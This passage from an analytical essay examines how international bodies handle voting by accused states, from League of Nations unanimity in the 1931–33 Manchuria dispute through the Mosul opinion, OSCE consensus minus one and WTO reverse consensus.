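India could still refuse to join the treaty after losing the power to block it. It has never signed, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The text had to reach New York unchanged, so it kept the clause naming the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. India is one of them, and its refusal is one of the reasons the ban is still not in force.

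Governments can also leave the blocked forum before they start negotiating, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

Leaving a forum that requires consensus helps states less when they want a finding of noncompliance than when they want a new treaty. This is because a treaty is useful to the states that join even if one stays out, while a finding is meant to change the behaviour of the state that rejects it. The General Assembly can condemn that state but cannot order sanctions. Governments do not need consensus among a treaty's parties to ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate suspected use of biological or chemical weapons. That option would not have helped in 2022, because Russia alleged illegal research rather than use. Investigators also still need permission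 to enter a country.

### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus mainly argue two things. The first is that powerful states will stay in a treaty only if the others cannot outvote them, a worry that also lay behind the League of Nations' unanimity rule. The bans on mines and nuclear weapons partly support this claim, though the states that stayed out disliked the obligations themselves and might not have joined under any voting rule. The second is that small states need protection from hostile majorities because they have little else to bargain with. Cuba's position in 1997 is a fair example. CBW Events reports that at the working group in February 2026, some delegations argued that consensus underpins multilateral diplomacy in general, while others complained that it gives each state a veto.

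Small states seem to gain less from the consensus rule in practice than in theory. Most of the states that blocked findings in these cases were nuclear-armed: the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. A small country has the same formal veto, but it is easier to threaten or buy off. However, small states may have blocked some texts without leaving a record, because sponsors drop a text once they hear that a state will object.

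The case for consensus is also weaker when states are judging a breach than when they are writing a treaty, because the accused government has already accepted the obligation. It may have accepted only because it expected to be able to block a finding. But all five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the IAEA and the OPCW, where other states can outvote them, though their veto over Security Council sanctions may have made that easier to accept.

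## League of Nations unanimity and the Manchuria dispute, 1931 to 1933

The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, gave nearly every member a veto over nearly every decision. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, made an exception for formal reports on disputes, where the votes of the disputing states did not count. The League used both procedures after Japan invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China. In October 1931 Japan's vote alone defeated a resolution telling it to withdraw. In February 1933 the League adopted a formal report condemning Japan, whose vote against it did not count.

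### Whose votes the Covenant counted

The League had an Assembly of all its members and a smaller Council, which had 14 seats in 1931. Article 5, as given in UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations*, required "the agreement of all the Members of the League represented at the meeting" for decisions in either body. A state could block a decision by attending and voting no, but not by staying away. Procedural matters, expressly including the appointment of committees to investigate particular matters, needed only a majority.

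Article 11 let any member bring a war or a threat of war before the League, which could then take "any action that may be deemed wise and effectual". The article had no voting rule, so Article 5 applied, and in practice the Council counted the votes of the parties to the dispute. Lawyers disagreed about whether it should, and a 1925 opinion of the League's court on the Mosul border dispute suggested it should not. Counting the parties' votes made some sense for mediation, since a settlement needs both sides' agreement, but less sense when the Council was calling on an invader to withdraw.

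Article 15 of the League Covenant dealt with disputes "likely to lead to a rupture". The Council first had to try to settle the dispute. If it failed, it had to publish a report with the facts and its recommendations. A majority could adopt the report, but it had legal force only if every Council member other than the parties agreed to it. If they did, all League members promised not to go to war with a party that followed the recommendations. Otherwise, each League member kept the right to take whatever action it thought necessary.

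Either party could have the dispute moved to the Assembly. Under paragraph 10 of Article 15, an Assembly report had the same force as a unanimous Council report if all the Council members and a majority of the other member states supported it, again excluding the parties. This early concurrent majority rule denied the accused state a veto but gave one to every other Council member, including Britain and France.

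Article 16 covered sanctions. It required members to cut off trade at once with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. It did not name a body to decide when this had happened, and in practice each government judged for itself.

### The vote of 24 October 1931

On 18 September 1931, a small explosion occurred on the South Manchurian Railway near Mukden. Japan controlled the railway and had a treaty right to keep troops in a zone along it. The Japanese army blamed Chinese saboteurs and began seizing towns. China appealed to the League under Article 11 on 21 September.

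Japan agreed to the first resolution, adopted on 30 September. It recorded Japan's promise to withdraw its troops into the railway zone as rapidly as possible, to the extent that the safety of Japanese residents was assured. The promise included no deadline, and on 8 October Japanese aircraft bombed Chinchow, well outside the zone.

Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister, chaired the Council when it met again that month. He wanted to invite the United States, which had never joined the League, to sit in. Japan's delegate, Kenkichi Yoshizawa, objected and invoked the unanimity rule. According to TIME's *World Waltz*, Briand ruled that an invitation was a procedural matter, and after three and a half hours of argument he announced, "Decided unanimously, excepting for one vote." Procedural matters needed only a majority, so the invitation went out.

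On 24 October the Council voted on two drafts. Japan's draft would have required China to agree with Japan on the principles of their future relations before Japanese troops withdrew, and it lost by 13 votes to 1. The Council's draft, printed by the League of Nations (1931), called on Japan to start withdrawing immediately and finish before the next meeting on 16 November. China was to guarantee the safety of Japanese residents in the places the troops left. Thirteen members, including China, voted for this draft, and Japan voted against it.

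Seán Lester, the Irish delegate, believed the vote was the Council's first public roll call. In *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe* (1931), he told Dublin that unanimity had failed and that the resolution did not bind the parties. Briand was less clear. *The Report of the Assembly of the League of Nations* (1933), a comment in an American law journal, records that he declared the draft "adopted unanimously except for one vote". He had used almost the same words about the Americans, but this time they had no legal effect. According to the comment, nobody made it clear at the time that the draft had failed, and only the Assembly's 1933 report settled the point.

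Some observers hoped that the vote of 13 to 1 would influence Japan whatever its legal effect. Lester called the result "a heavy moral defeat" for Tokyo. The Spectator's *The League and Manchuria*, published on 31 October, called the "virtual unanimity" impressive and Japanese indifference to it hard to believe. But the deadline passed with the troops still in place, and on 19 November they captured Tsitsihar, far to the north. Briand had complained about the unanimity rule. Papers Past's *No Agreement*, a wire report in a New Zealand newspaper, quotes him attributing the slow progress to the need for unanimity "including that of the disputing parties". Without the votes of China and Japan, the result would have been 12 to 0 and the Council would have adopted the text.

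### An inquiry that Japan could accept

China had asked for a commission of inquiry on 22 September. Japan agreed only in November, after talks with Briand (Papers Past's *The League Council* reported its consent on the 20th), and the Council set up the commission unanimously on 10 December. In a second article, on 12 December, The Spectator complained that the resolution had lost every word that might cause Japan "the smallest discomfort", and that it stressed the commission's limits more than its powers.

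The mandate, reprinted in *李顿调查团档案文献集*, a Chinese collection of documents on the inquiry, required five commissioners to "study on the spot" and report on "any circumstance" that threatened peace between the two countries. The inquiry's scope therefore included China's civil wars and its boycotts of Japanese goods as much as the Japanese army. *The League of Nations Starts Its Conciliation Machinery* notes that the commissioners were to supply information, not to work out a final settlement.

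The unanimity rule does not fully explain the delay and the soft wording. Article 5 of the Covenant allowed a majority to appoint investigating committees, and Briand had just interpreted "procedure" broadly to invite the United States. The Council could probably have created the commission in September over Japan's objection. But the commissioners would have had to travel through territory held by the Japanese army, so they needed Japan's cooperation under any voting rule.

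The Earl of Lytton, a British politician, led the commission, whose other members were an Italian, a Frenchman, an American and a German. They set out in February 1932. In March, while they were in the Far East, Manchuria's new Japanese-backed authorities proclaimed it an independent state called Manchukuo.

The Lytton Report, published in October 1932, found that the Japanese operations on the night of the explosion "cannot be regarded as measures of legitimate self-defence", according to the summary in Papers Past's *Manchurian Dispute*, though the officers there might have believed that they were defending themselves. TIME's *Five Wise Westerners* quotes the report's finding that no "genuine and spontaneous independence movement" had created Manchukuo. The report also criticized China. It held the ruling Nationalist Party responsible for the boycotts and described a central government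 that had repeatedly had to fight for its existence.

The commissioners reported facts from which a breach followed fairly directly and left governments to draw the conclusion, much as OPCW inspectors do now. They did not say who had set off the explosion, declare that Japan had broken the Covenant, or call it an aggressor. They also went beyond reporting facts by proposing a settlement in which Manchuria would be self-governing under Chinese sovereignty, because they thought that simply returning to the position before September 1931 would bring back the old quarrels.

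### Forty-two votes to one

China had meanwhile changed procedures. It invoked Article 15 in January 1932 and had the dispute moved to the Assembly in February. The Assembly referred it to a Committee of Nineteen, which waited for Lytton's report, tried and failed to reconcile the parties, and then drafted its own report.

This draft went further than Lytton's. According to Papers Past's *Japan in Manchuria*, it rejected the plea of self-defence for the later campaigns as well as for the first night, and said that even a state acting in self-defence keeps its obligations under the Covenant. It asked Japan to withdraw its troops into the railway zone and committed League members not to recognise Manchukuo. But it did not say that Japan had resorted to war in breach of the Covenant, a finding that would have brought in sanctions under Article 16. Britain's veto may help explain this restraint.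 The report needed the agreement of every Council member outside the dispute, and Sir John Simon, Britain's foreign secretary, had often defended Japan in Geneva.

The Assembly voted on the report on 24 February 1933. In TIME's account, delegations answered yes one after another, in French alphabetical order, until Yosuke Matsuoka, Japan's chief delegate, "barked his sharp 'No!'" The count was 42 to 1, with Siam abstaining and 13 states, most of them Latin American, absent or not voting. Paul Hymans of Belgium, the Assembly's president, ruled that the report had been adopted unanimously because the votes of China and Japan had no effect.

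The rule required less agreement than the word "unanimously" suggests. Of the League's 57 members, leaving out the two parties, paragraph 10 required the agreement of all 12 remaining Council members and at least 22 of the other 43 states. The report got all 12 and 29 of the 43. It would still have had legal force if seven more small states had followed Siam, but not if Britain, France, Italy or Germany had voted no.

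Matsuoka then read a declaration that Japan had reached "the limit of their endeavours to co-operate" with the League over China, and led his delegation out of the hall. TIME's *World v. Japan*, written before the vote, reported that the Japanese cabinet had already advised the Emperor that Japan must leave the League if the Assembly adopted the report. Japan gave formal notice on 27 March, and its withdrawal took effect two years later, according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*.

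Little else happened after the vote. In a second resolution that day, the Assembly created an advisory committee to "follow the situation" and help members coordinate their attitudes (League of Nations, 1933). The League invited the United States and the Soviet Union to take part. The United States endorsed the League's findings and offered a nonvoting representative, while the Soviet Union declined to join, according to the replies printed in the notes to *League of Nations Assembly Report on the Sino-Japanese Dispute* (1933). Britain stopped licensing new arms exports to both China and Japan but let its manufacturers fill existing orders. China's legation in London had protested in advance that an embargo on both countries would help Japan, which already had far more weapons. Within about two weeks of the vote, the Japanese army had overrun another province, Jehol.

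The promise not to recognise Manchukuo lasted better, perhaps because members could keep it without taking any action. El Salvador, which was absent from the February 1933 vote, broke it in 1934.

### Matsuoka's objections

Japan objected to both the evidence and the judges. *Observations of the Japanese Government* (League of Nations, 1932), Tokyo's reply to the Lytton report, sets out the first objection at length. It complained that the commissioners had spent six weeks in Manchuria when a year "would not have been too long", and that they had relied on newspaper articles, letters from casual correspondents and private conversations, which Japan could not trace and refute. The complaint about sources has some merit, since an accused state should be able to answer the evidence against it. But the same reply called the report a "valuable compendium of events", and the occupation was not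 in doubt.

Before the vote, Matsuoka (1933) argued in *Japan's Case in the Sino-Japanese Dispute* that the League was wrong to apply the Covenant to China as if it were a real member state. Article 1 admitted only "fully self-governing" states, and he said China was not one because its government in Nanking ran fewer than four of the 18 provinces and had never really ruled Manchuria. Japan, he said, had brought order, railways and hospitals to Manchuria, none of which the draft report mentioned. He warned that adopting it would encourage China to defy Japan and make the fighting worse. He also asked whether Americans would accept international control of the Panama Canal Zone, or whether the British would accept it in Egypt.

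Matsuoka's comparison with Panama and Egypt was his best argument, and it was awkward for the Assembly, whose members included colonial powers with permanent seats on the Council. It showed that some of the states judging Japan were hypocritical, but not that Japan was entitled to take Manchuria by force. His claims about disorder in China, which the Lytton Report had largely accepted, did not establish that either.

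He did not attack the voting rule or object in either of his speeches that day that the League had ignored Japan's vote, and in his closing declaration he accepted that the Assembly had adopted the report. In its notice of withdrawal, as the Office of the Historian summarises it, Japan complained of "gross errors" and irreconcilable views on peace but did not mention procedure. Japan had been willing to raise procedural points in 1931, when it objected loudly to Briand's ruling on the Americans. It had little ground to object this time, because a treaty it had helped to draft excluded the parties' votes. Iran, by contrast, complained about procedure after the IAEA Board's referral in 2026.

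### How much the rule mattered

Jurists of the time tended to blame the unanimity rule. Jeanneret's Swiss thesis, *Le rôle du Conseil de la S.D.N*, argues that the Covenant gave the Council the job of stopping aggression and then paralysed it by requiring the consent of the interested states. In Jeanneret's view, the nation under attack was therefore abandoned and force triumphed. This account fits the vote of October 1931 very well, but not that of February 1933, because by then the League had got round Japan's veto and China was no better off.

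Historians have mostly focused on the great powers instead, and disagree about what held them back. Christopher Thorne's *The Limits of Foreign Policy* stresses the many simultaneous constraints on Western governments, including their poor understanding of changes in Japanese politics. In *Rules of the Game*, a 1973 review of the book on ChinaFile, John Gittings calls this an alibi. He thinks the powers let Japan go ahead because Japan, unlike China, belonged to the same imperialist club as they did. This is close to Matsuoka's point about Panama, made from the opposite side. An older dispute concerns the League itself. Frank Walters, its former deputy secretary-general, argued in 1952 that the system was sound and the great powers had failed to support it. Gerhart Niemeyer replied that great powers always follow their own interests, so a system that does not allow for this is badly designed.

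Exactly sixteen months separated the two votes, but the voting rule accounts for only part of that time. China could have used Article 15 from the start but waited four months to do so. Most of the following year was spent on attempts at conciliation and on the inquiry, which the League would have wanted under any rule. The choice of Article 11 therefore probably delayed the second vote by about four months, plus whatever time Japan gained by holding up the inquiry.

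Even a few months' delay may have mattered. In October 1931 Japan still officially intended to withdraw, and Lester thought an evacuation was possible. By February 1933 Japan held nearly all of Manchuria and had recognised Manchukuo, so obeying the League would have meant dismantling a state. But TIME reported in October 1931 that the foreign minister, Baron Shidehara, had already told Briand that Japan would reject recommendations that included withdrawal within three weeks. Shidehara was considered a moderate, and the army was not taking orders from him. Japan would probably have refused a binding resolution too.

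Later cases support the same conclusion. In October 1935 the members of the Council found that Italy had broken Article 12 of the Covenant by invading Ethiopia. This time sanctions followed, but they were too weak to stop the conquest, and the League lifted them in July 1936. The Covenant's voting rules had not changed since 1933, so they cannot explain why governments acted against Italy and not against Japan. In September 1938, with Japan now fighting a much larger war in China, the Council declared that Article 16 applied and that members could adopt sanctions individually. It also observed in a report (League of Nations, 1938) that the cooperation needed for joint action was "not yet assured". No member imposed sanctions, although each could have done so without another vote.

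## Whether the accused state may vote, and consensus minus one

The League of Nations could ignore Japan's vote in 1933 because the Covenant had an express clause requiring it. Many treaties have no such clause, so a council that works by unanimity must decide for itself whether a state can block a decision about its own conduct. The League's court in The Hague considered this problem in 1925 in a border dispute over the province of Mosul.

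### The Mosul opinion

Turkey and Britain both claimed Mosul after the First World War, Britain on behalf of Iraq, which it governed under a League mandate. The Treaty of Lausanne of 1923 gave them nine months to agree on a border. If they failed, the dispute would go to the League Council. They did not agree, and the Council asked the court whether its decision would bind them, whether it had to be unanimous, and whether Turkey and Britain could vote.

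The Permanent Court of International Justice's *Interpretation of the Treaty of Lausanne, Article 3, paragraph 2* (1925), usually called the Mosul opinion, held that the League Council's decision in the dispute between Britain and Turkey would be binding and had to be unanimous. Both states could vote, but their votes would not count in determining unanimity.

The Treaty of Lausanne didn't say how the Council should vote, so the judges started from the Council's ordinary rule of unanimity. They thought it suited a body of government representatives, whose decisions carried authority because all the powers represented agreed. But the Covenant already excluded the parties' votes when the Council reported on a dispute under Article 15, and the offender's vote when it expelled a member under Article 16. The judges took these clauses to reflect a "well-known rule that no one can be judge in his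 own suit", and they applied it to the Mosul dispute. They also reasoned that if Britain and Turkey both had to accept the decision, each could veto it, and the border the treaty was meant to guarantee might never be settled.

An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, calls the court's use of this maxim absurd, arguing that Article 15 dealt with recommendations, while the Mosul decision would be binding. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer who praised the opinion, conceded that it departed from the letter of the text. The objection is fair as a reading of the Covenant, but a state has even more reason to block a binding decision than a recommendation. Turkey had a better grievance because, according to The Spectator (1925), Lord Curzon, Britain's negotiator at Lausanne, had mistakenly told the Turks that they would be able to vote.

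The Council took up the court's opinion in December 1925. Turkey's representative, Munir Bey, argued that a council of diplomats and politicians had no right to act as an arbitrator. The Spectator reports that the British representative "naturally did not vote", that Munir Bey ostentatiously did, and that the result was unanimous. The Council had already applied the new rule in the vote to adopt it, since Turkey's opposition would have been enough to defeat the opinion under the old one. Days later it awarded most of the province to Iraq. Turkey at first rejected the award, but in June 1926 it accepted the border in a treaty with Britain and Iraq, in return for a share of the oil revenue.

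### What later treaties say

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter applies the principle to only part of the Security Council's work. In decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), this duty applies only if the decision is not procedural, it falls under Chapter VI or a related clause on regional settlements, there is a dispute, and the Council member is a party to it. Permanent members have to abstain too. Sanctions and the use of force come under Chapter VII, where an accused permanent member keeps its veto.

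Council members have mostly ignored even this limited duty. The latest obligatory abstention cited in Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008) dates from 1960, when Argentina abstained on its own complaint about Israel's capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann on Argentine soil. Argentina was the accuser and had no veto to give up. Russia vetoed draft resolutions on its own actions in Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. The Procedure of the UN Security Council records that in October 2014 Australia and Ukraine both called for the rule to be applied, and *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (Kato, 2025) makes the legal case for reviving it. There seems to be no full count of violations, partly because violations are hard to identify. The Council often does not state which chapter it is acting under, its members can call a dispute a "situation",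 and no court routinely reviews the question.

Complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention arguably fall under Chapter VI. If so, the United States and Russia should both have abstained in November 2022, when Russia asked the Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The draft would have failed anyway, with one vote in favour instead of two. The duty to abstain would have mattered more in a complaint against the Soviet Union over its secret weapons programme, because the Soviet Union would have lost its veto over the investigation.

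The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs civil aviation, has a stricter rule. Article 84 lets the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) decide disputes about the convention, but bars a Council member from voting on "any dispute to which it is a party". The Council first decided the merits of a dispute about the convention on 12 May 2025, according to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case* (2025).

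The case concerned Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a surface-to-air missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. Australia and the Netherlands argued that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council found their claims "well founded in fact and in law", in ICAO's words. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) describes the majority as large and says that the Council would next consider reparation. The two states wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate with them.

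The bar on voting did not affect Russia, which had no seat on the Council. It had failed to win re-election in 2022, and it failed again in 2025, as the Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Russia blocked from ICAO Council* recounts. Australia did have a seat, so the bar took a vote away from the accusers. The bar can hurt accusers more than the accused because Article 52 of the convention requires a majority of all Council members, or 19 of 36. Barring an accuser therefore removes a yes vote, while barring an accused state has the same effect on the count as letting it vote no.

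Russia appealed the verdict to the International Court of Justice, according to *Russia fails to reclaim ICAO Council seat*, a news summary from Particle News. The Chicago Convention allows such appeals, but few arms control treaties give a state found in noncompliance a comparable right.

The IAEA Statute does not bar an accused state from voting. Article VI gives each member of the Board of Governors one vote and makes no exception for its own case, and Article XII.C, on noncompliance, doesn't add one. When the Board deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, by 26 votes to 2, Russia cast one of the two votes against. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the inspected state from the decision on whether to stop a challenge inspection, but has no general bar on states voting in their own case.

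An IAEA member can, however, lose its vote for falling behind on its contributions. Under Article XIX, a state whose unpaid contributions equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two years "shall have no vote in the Agency", unless the General Conference decides that the arrears were beyond the state's control. The UN Charter and the Chemical Weapons Convention have nearly identical clauses. Venezuela reportedly could not vote for this reason in June 2026, when only 34 of the Board's 35 members voted or abstained on the Iran resolution.

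An IAEA member that is two years behind with its dues loses its vote on every subject, whether or not it has been accused of anything, and regains it by paying. The rule does not address whether a state may judge its own case, so a government that inspectors suspect of hiding a weapons programme keeps its vote unless it is also that far behind. The rule can still affect a finding by preventing a supporter of the accused from voting. Venezuela, which cast the only vote against the Board's 2005 finding on Iran, could not have done so if it had lost its vote over arrears.

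### When one vote changes the result

This omission from the IAEA Statute matters less than it seems. For a council of 35 states that includes the accused, the table shows when the accused's no vote would defeat a finding that would otherwise pass.

| Rule | When the accused's vote is decisive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, present and voting | The others favour the finding by exactly one vote | 17 to 16 becomes 17 to 17, a tie, and fails |
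| Two-thirds, present and voting | The others reach two-thirds with at most one yes vote to spare | 22 to 11 becomes 22 to 12 and fails |
| Two-thirds of all members | Never, if the threshold stays fixed | 24 yes votes are needed whether the accused votes no or stays away |
| Unanimity | All the others agree | 34 to 0 becomes 34 to 1 and fails |

Under a simple majority, the accused state's vote can't change the result if the other 34 states all vote yes or no, because an even number of votes can't split by a margin of one. Actual margins are also far wider than one vote. If Iran had held a seat in November 2024, the Board would have censured it by 19 votes to 4 instead of 19 to 3.

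Where the threshold is two-thirds of all members, barring the accused state from voting makes a finding easier to reach only if the drafters also exclude that state from the total. In the OPCW's Executive Council, excluding it would lower the requirement from 28 votes to 27. A treaty that bars the accused state from voting should therefore specify whether that state still counts toward the total.

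Under unanimity, recusal takes away the accused's veto but leaves every other member with one.

### An accused party with 28 votes

The table assumes that the accused has one vote. The European Union had many more when it faced a finding under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public rights to environmental information, a say in decisions, and access to courts.

ClientEarth, an environmental law group, complained in 2008 that EU law made it too hard for the public to challenge the EU's environmental decisions in court. In March 2017 the convention's Compliance Committee, a body of independent experts, agreed that the EU was breaking paragraphs 3 and 4 of Article 9. The Meeting of the Parties, which brings together all the member states and the EU, was due to endorse the finding that September in Budva, Montenegro. It had endorsed every earlier finding against a country, according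 to *EU slammed for lack of respect for rule of law*, a statement by the EEB, a federation of environmental groups.

The EU, citing the separation of powers, wanted the meeting to "take note" of the finding instead of endorsing it. Part of the problem lay in the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, and the Council of the EU (2017) said that it could not instruct that court or make recommendations to it. This was a real constitutional difficulty, but many governments found in breach of a treaty could plead something similar, and international law does not normally accept it as an excuse. ClientEarth, which had a stake in the case, argued that only endorsement would make the finding binding. In a statement attached to the Council's decision, the European Commission said that the EU would vote against the finding if the meeting rejected its amendments.

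That was a serious threat because the Aarhus Convention lets the EU cast as many votes as it has member states in the treaty, provided those states don't vote themselves. In 2017 this gave the EU 28 of 46 votes, or 61 per cent, enough to defeat any text even under a simple majority. Barring only the EU as an organisation would have achieved little, since its members could then have voted separately. Barring the members too would have left 18 states to decide for all 46.

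The parties did not vote on the finding against the EU. WECF's *6th meeting of the parties to the Aarhus Convention*, an account by another campaign group, says that the EU's refusal dominated the first days in Budva. After long negotiations, the parties postponed the decision to their next regular meeting, which Berny's *Failing to preach by example?* dates to 2021. The EU changed its law in October 2021, and the parties endorsed the finding later that month. At the same session they postponed a second finding against the EU, on challenges to state aid. A Council of the EU paper for the 2025 session proposed that decisions on some findings could again be postponed, this time because the deadlines were too short.

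The 2017 finding eventually led to a change in the law despite the delay. Campaigners could use the independent experts' conclusion without an endorsement because it was already published. But a state with one vote would probably not have had four years to bring its law into compliance first.

### Yugoslavia and the Prague Document

Consensus minus one applies the Mosul principle to bodies that don't vote. The best-known version comes from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), known since 1995 as the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It includes European states, the former Soviet republics, the United States and Canada, and decides by consensus.

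Its members had considered ways to bypass a lone objector before. Zagorski (2022), in *A Contested Consensus Rule*, recalls that in 1983 Malta held up the final document of a meeting in Madrid after the other 34 states had accepted it. Those states considered endorsing the text through 34 separate statements, which would have left the consensus rule formally intact, but Malta gave way in September before they had to try it.

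The break-up of Yugoslavia led the members to change the rule. In its Prague Document, the CSCE (1992) allowed its ministers or senior officials to act "in the absence of the consent of the State concerned", but only "in cases of clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. They could adopt political declarations or take other political steps outside the state's territory, but could not send anyone into the country against its will.

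The members used the Prague rule within four months of adopting it. On 12 May 1992 the senior officials condemned Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia and decided to act on the crisis without its consent until the end of June. On 10 July they excluded it from all meetings, according to Perry (1998), *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia*. Yugoslavia complained that a forum for dialogue was becoming one for "accusations and punishment". Its foreign ministry admitted of the May decision that it "could neither accept it nor prevent its adoption" because of the Prague rule, in a statement that Djoric (1992), *Letter dated 13 May 1992*, passed on to the UN.

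The suspension did little to change Yugoslavia's behaviour. Yugoslavia could not attend meetings but kept its duties under the CSCE's agreements, including paying a share of the budget. The sanctions that hurt it came from the UN Security Council. The CSCE had sent missions to Kosovo, Sandjak and Vojvodina in September 1992, and by the next summer it was asking for their return as a condition of readmission. Belgrade answered that it would admit missions, as other members did, once it had its seat back. Exclusion had given it an argument for keeping observers out of the places that most needed them. The dispute, which Perry describes as a "chicken and egg" problem, was still going on in 1998 while fighting spread in Kosovo.

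Consensus also made the suspension hard to undo. By 1998 Russia wanted Yugoslavia back, but all the members would have had to agree to end the suspension, whereas all but one had needed to agree to impose it. Perry notes that leaving the matter alone spared the members an open split. Yugoslavia returned on 7 November 2000, a month after the fall of its president, Slobodan Milošević. OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State* calls the suspension the only time the members have used consensus minus one.

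### Russia and the ozone treaty

In December 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol applied much the same rule, though they had never written it down. This 1987 treaty requires states to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Russia, whose economy had collapsed, had warned that it would miss the 1 January 1996 deadline and asked for up to five more years. A committee of ten parties recommended foreign aid for Russia's phase-out, along with monitoring and limits on exports of the chemicals. Russia rejected the limits.

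UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995) describes the last day in Vienna. Russia's delegate called the two disputed paragraphs "discriminatory measures and sanctions" and asked for a vote on his proposal to replace one and delete the other. Brazil asked about procedure, and the secretariat replied that by the practice of these meetings, a decision opposed by only one party was carried by consensus, with the objection noted in the report. Australia strongly supported this. The meeting then adopted the text "by consensus", and Russia said it regretted that the others had not accepted its position.

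Consensus minus one had little precedent. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, found only one earlier case, in 1994, when Japan, for technical reasons, reserved its position on the legal status of the treaty's fund. No one had used the practice against a state accused of breaking the treaty. It also conflicts with the usual meaning of consensus. Russia had a reasonable complaint that the matter should have gone to a vote. It would almost certainly have lost, since the treaty's rules allow a two-thirds majority to decide and 111 parties were represented, but a vote would have shown whether any other party agreed with it.

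The 1995 decision, UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, states that Russia was in compliance that year and that the parties expected noncompliance in 1996. The formal finding of noncompliance followed a year later in UNEP's *Decision VIII/25*, which also noted considerable progress. In 1998, according to UNEP's *Decision X/26*, Russia still expected to be in breach until at least 2000. It stopped producing the main ozone-depleting chemicals at the end of 2000.

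Russia cooperated with the decision it had opposed. Werksman reports that within months it was restricting exports and introducing licences to stop its neighbours from reselling the chemicals. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, had approved a first grant of $8.6 million for Russia and made further funding conditional on satisfactory answers to the ozone committee. Russia had never disputed that it would miss the deadline, and it needed the money. These circumstances probably explain its cooperation better than the procedure does. Yugoslavia, which denied responsibility for the war and was offered little except its seat, conceded much less.

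### One ally is enough

Yugoslavia in 1992 and Russia in 1995 were each the only state to object. If a second state had objected, consensus minus one would not have applied. Under the ozone treaty, a second objection would presumably have led to a vote that Russia would have lost. The OSCE cannot fall back on a vote, so a second objector there has a full veto.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 exposed this weakness. Just Security's *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions* explains that the OSCE cannot expel a state if even one other member supports it, and that Belarus supports Russia. PISM, a Polish research institute, likewise expected Belarus to block any decision on Russia's membership. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation that can expel members by a two-thirds vote, removed Russia within weeks of the invasion.

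The principle that nobody should judge their own case could perhaps be extended to Belarus, which let Russian troops attack from its territory. But treating Belarus as an accused party would itself require a decision, and under the OSCE's rules Belarus would have a say in it. An ally that had only given diplomatic support could not be excluded on this ground. Zagorski asks how far a rule of consensus minus one, two, three or four should go. Any fixed number gives the accused state a reason to find one more ally, and a number large enough to prevent that from blocking a decision would in effect make the rule a qualified majority.

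The OSCE's "consensus minus two" procedure wouldn't help, because it excludes the two states in a dispute, not an accused state and its ally. According to the OSCE, it lets ministers tell the two states to seek conciliation whether or not they agree. The Security and Human Rights Monitor reports that members have never used it. Members could write a new rule for expulsion only by consensus, so Russia could block it. Some observers also doubted that suspension would be wise. Arie Bloed, a longtime analyst of the organisation, expected Russia to leave if the others tried to suspend it, according to the Monitor.

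The same weakness would have appeared at the IAEA, where excluding Iran would not have stopped Russia and China from blocking a consensus.

OSCE members have bypassed consensus more successfully when they wanted facts instead of a verdict. Under the Moscow Mechanism of 1991, one state with a few supporters (five under the original rules, according to Zagorski) can send experts to investigate another state's human rights record without its consent. Turkmenistan in 2002 and Belarus in 2011 refused to cooperate with the experts but could not stop them from reporting. In March 2022, 45 states used the mechanism over Ukraine, and the experts reported the next month that Russian forces had clearly violated the laws of war. Russia could not block the report, but it could still prevent the OSCE's Permanent Council from adopting the report's conclusions.

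## Reverse consensus and decisions that stand unless blocked

Under reverse consensus, the OSCE would have had to accept its experts' 2022 conclusions on Ukraine unless every member agreed to reject them, so an objection from Ukraine alone would have prevented their rejection.

Under reverse consensus, a finding stands even if the members are divided, so someone other than the members must write it beforehand. The rule moves most of the power to the people who write the report and whoever appoints them. The World Trade Organization has used it since 1995.

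### How a trade ruling takes effect

All WTO members sit on the organization's Dispute Settlement Body. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* requires this body to decide by consensus, except on the steps that an accused government would most want to block.

The first exception covers the creation of a panel to hear the case. A government that accuses another of breaking trade rules must first hold talks with it, and can usually ask for a panel after 60 days without a settlement. The accused government can object once. The next time the request is on the agenda, the panel is created unless all members agree otherwise. The United States used its one objection to Brazil's request on 24 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the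 United States cannot block the panel.

A panel normally has three members, who serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments. If the two sides cannot agree on the members within 20 days, either can have the WTO's Director-General choose them, so the accused cannot stall by rejecting every candidate. Both sides can comment on a draft of the report. The panel should circulate its final report within nine months of being created.

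Members then get at least 20 days to read the report. Within 60 days of its circulation, the Dispute Settlement Body must adopt it unless one side appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it. The winning side can prevent a rejection by attending and objecting. Members appear never to have rejected a report.

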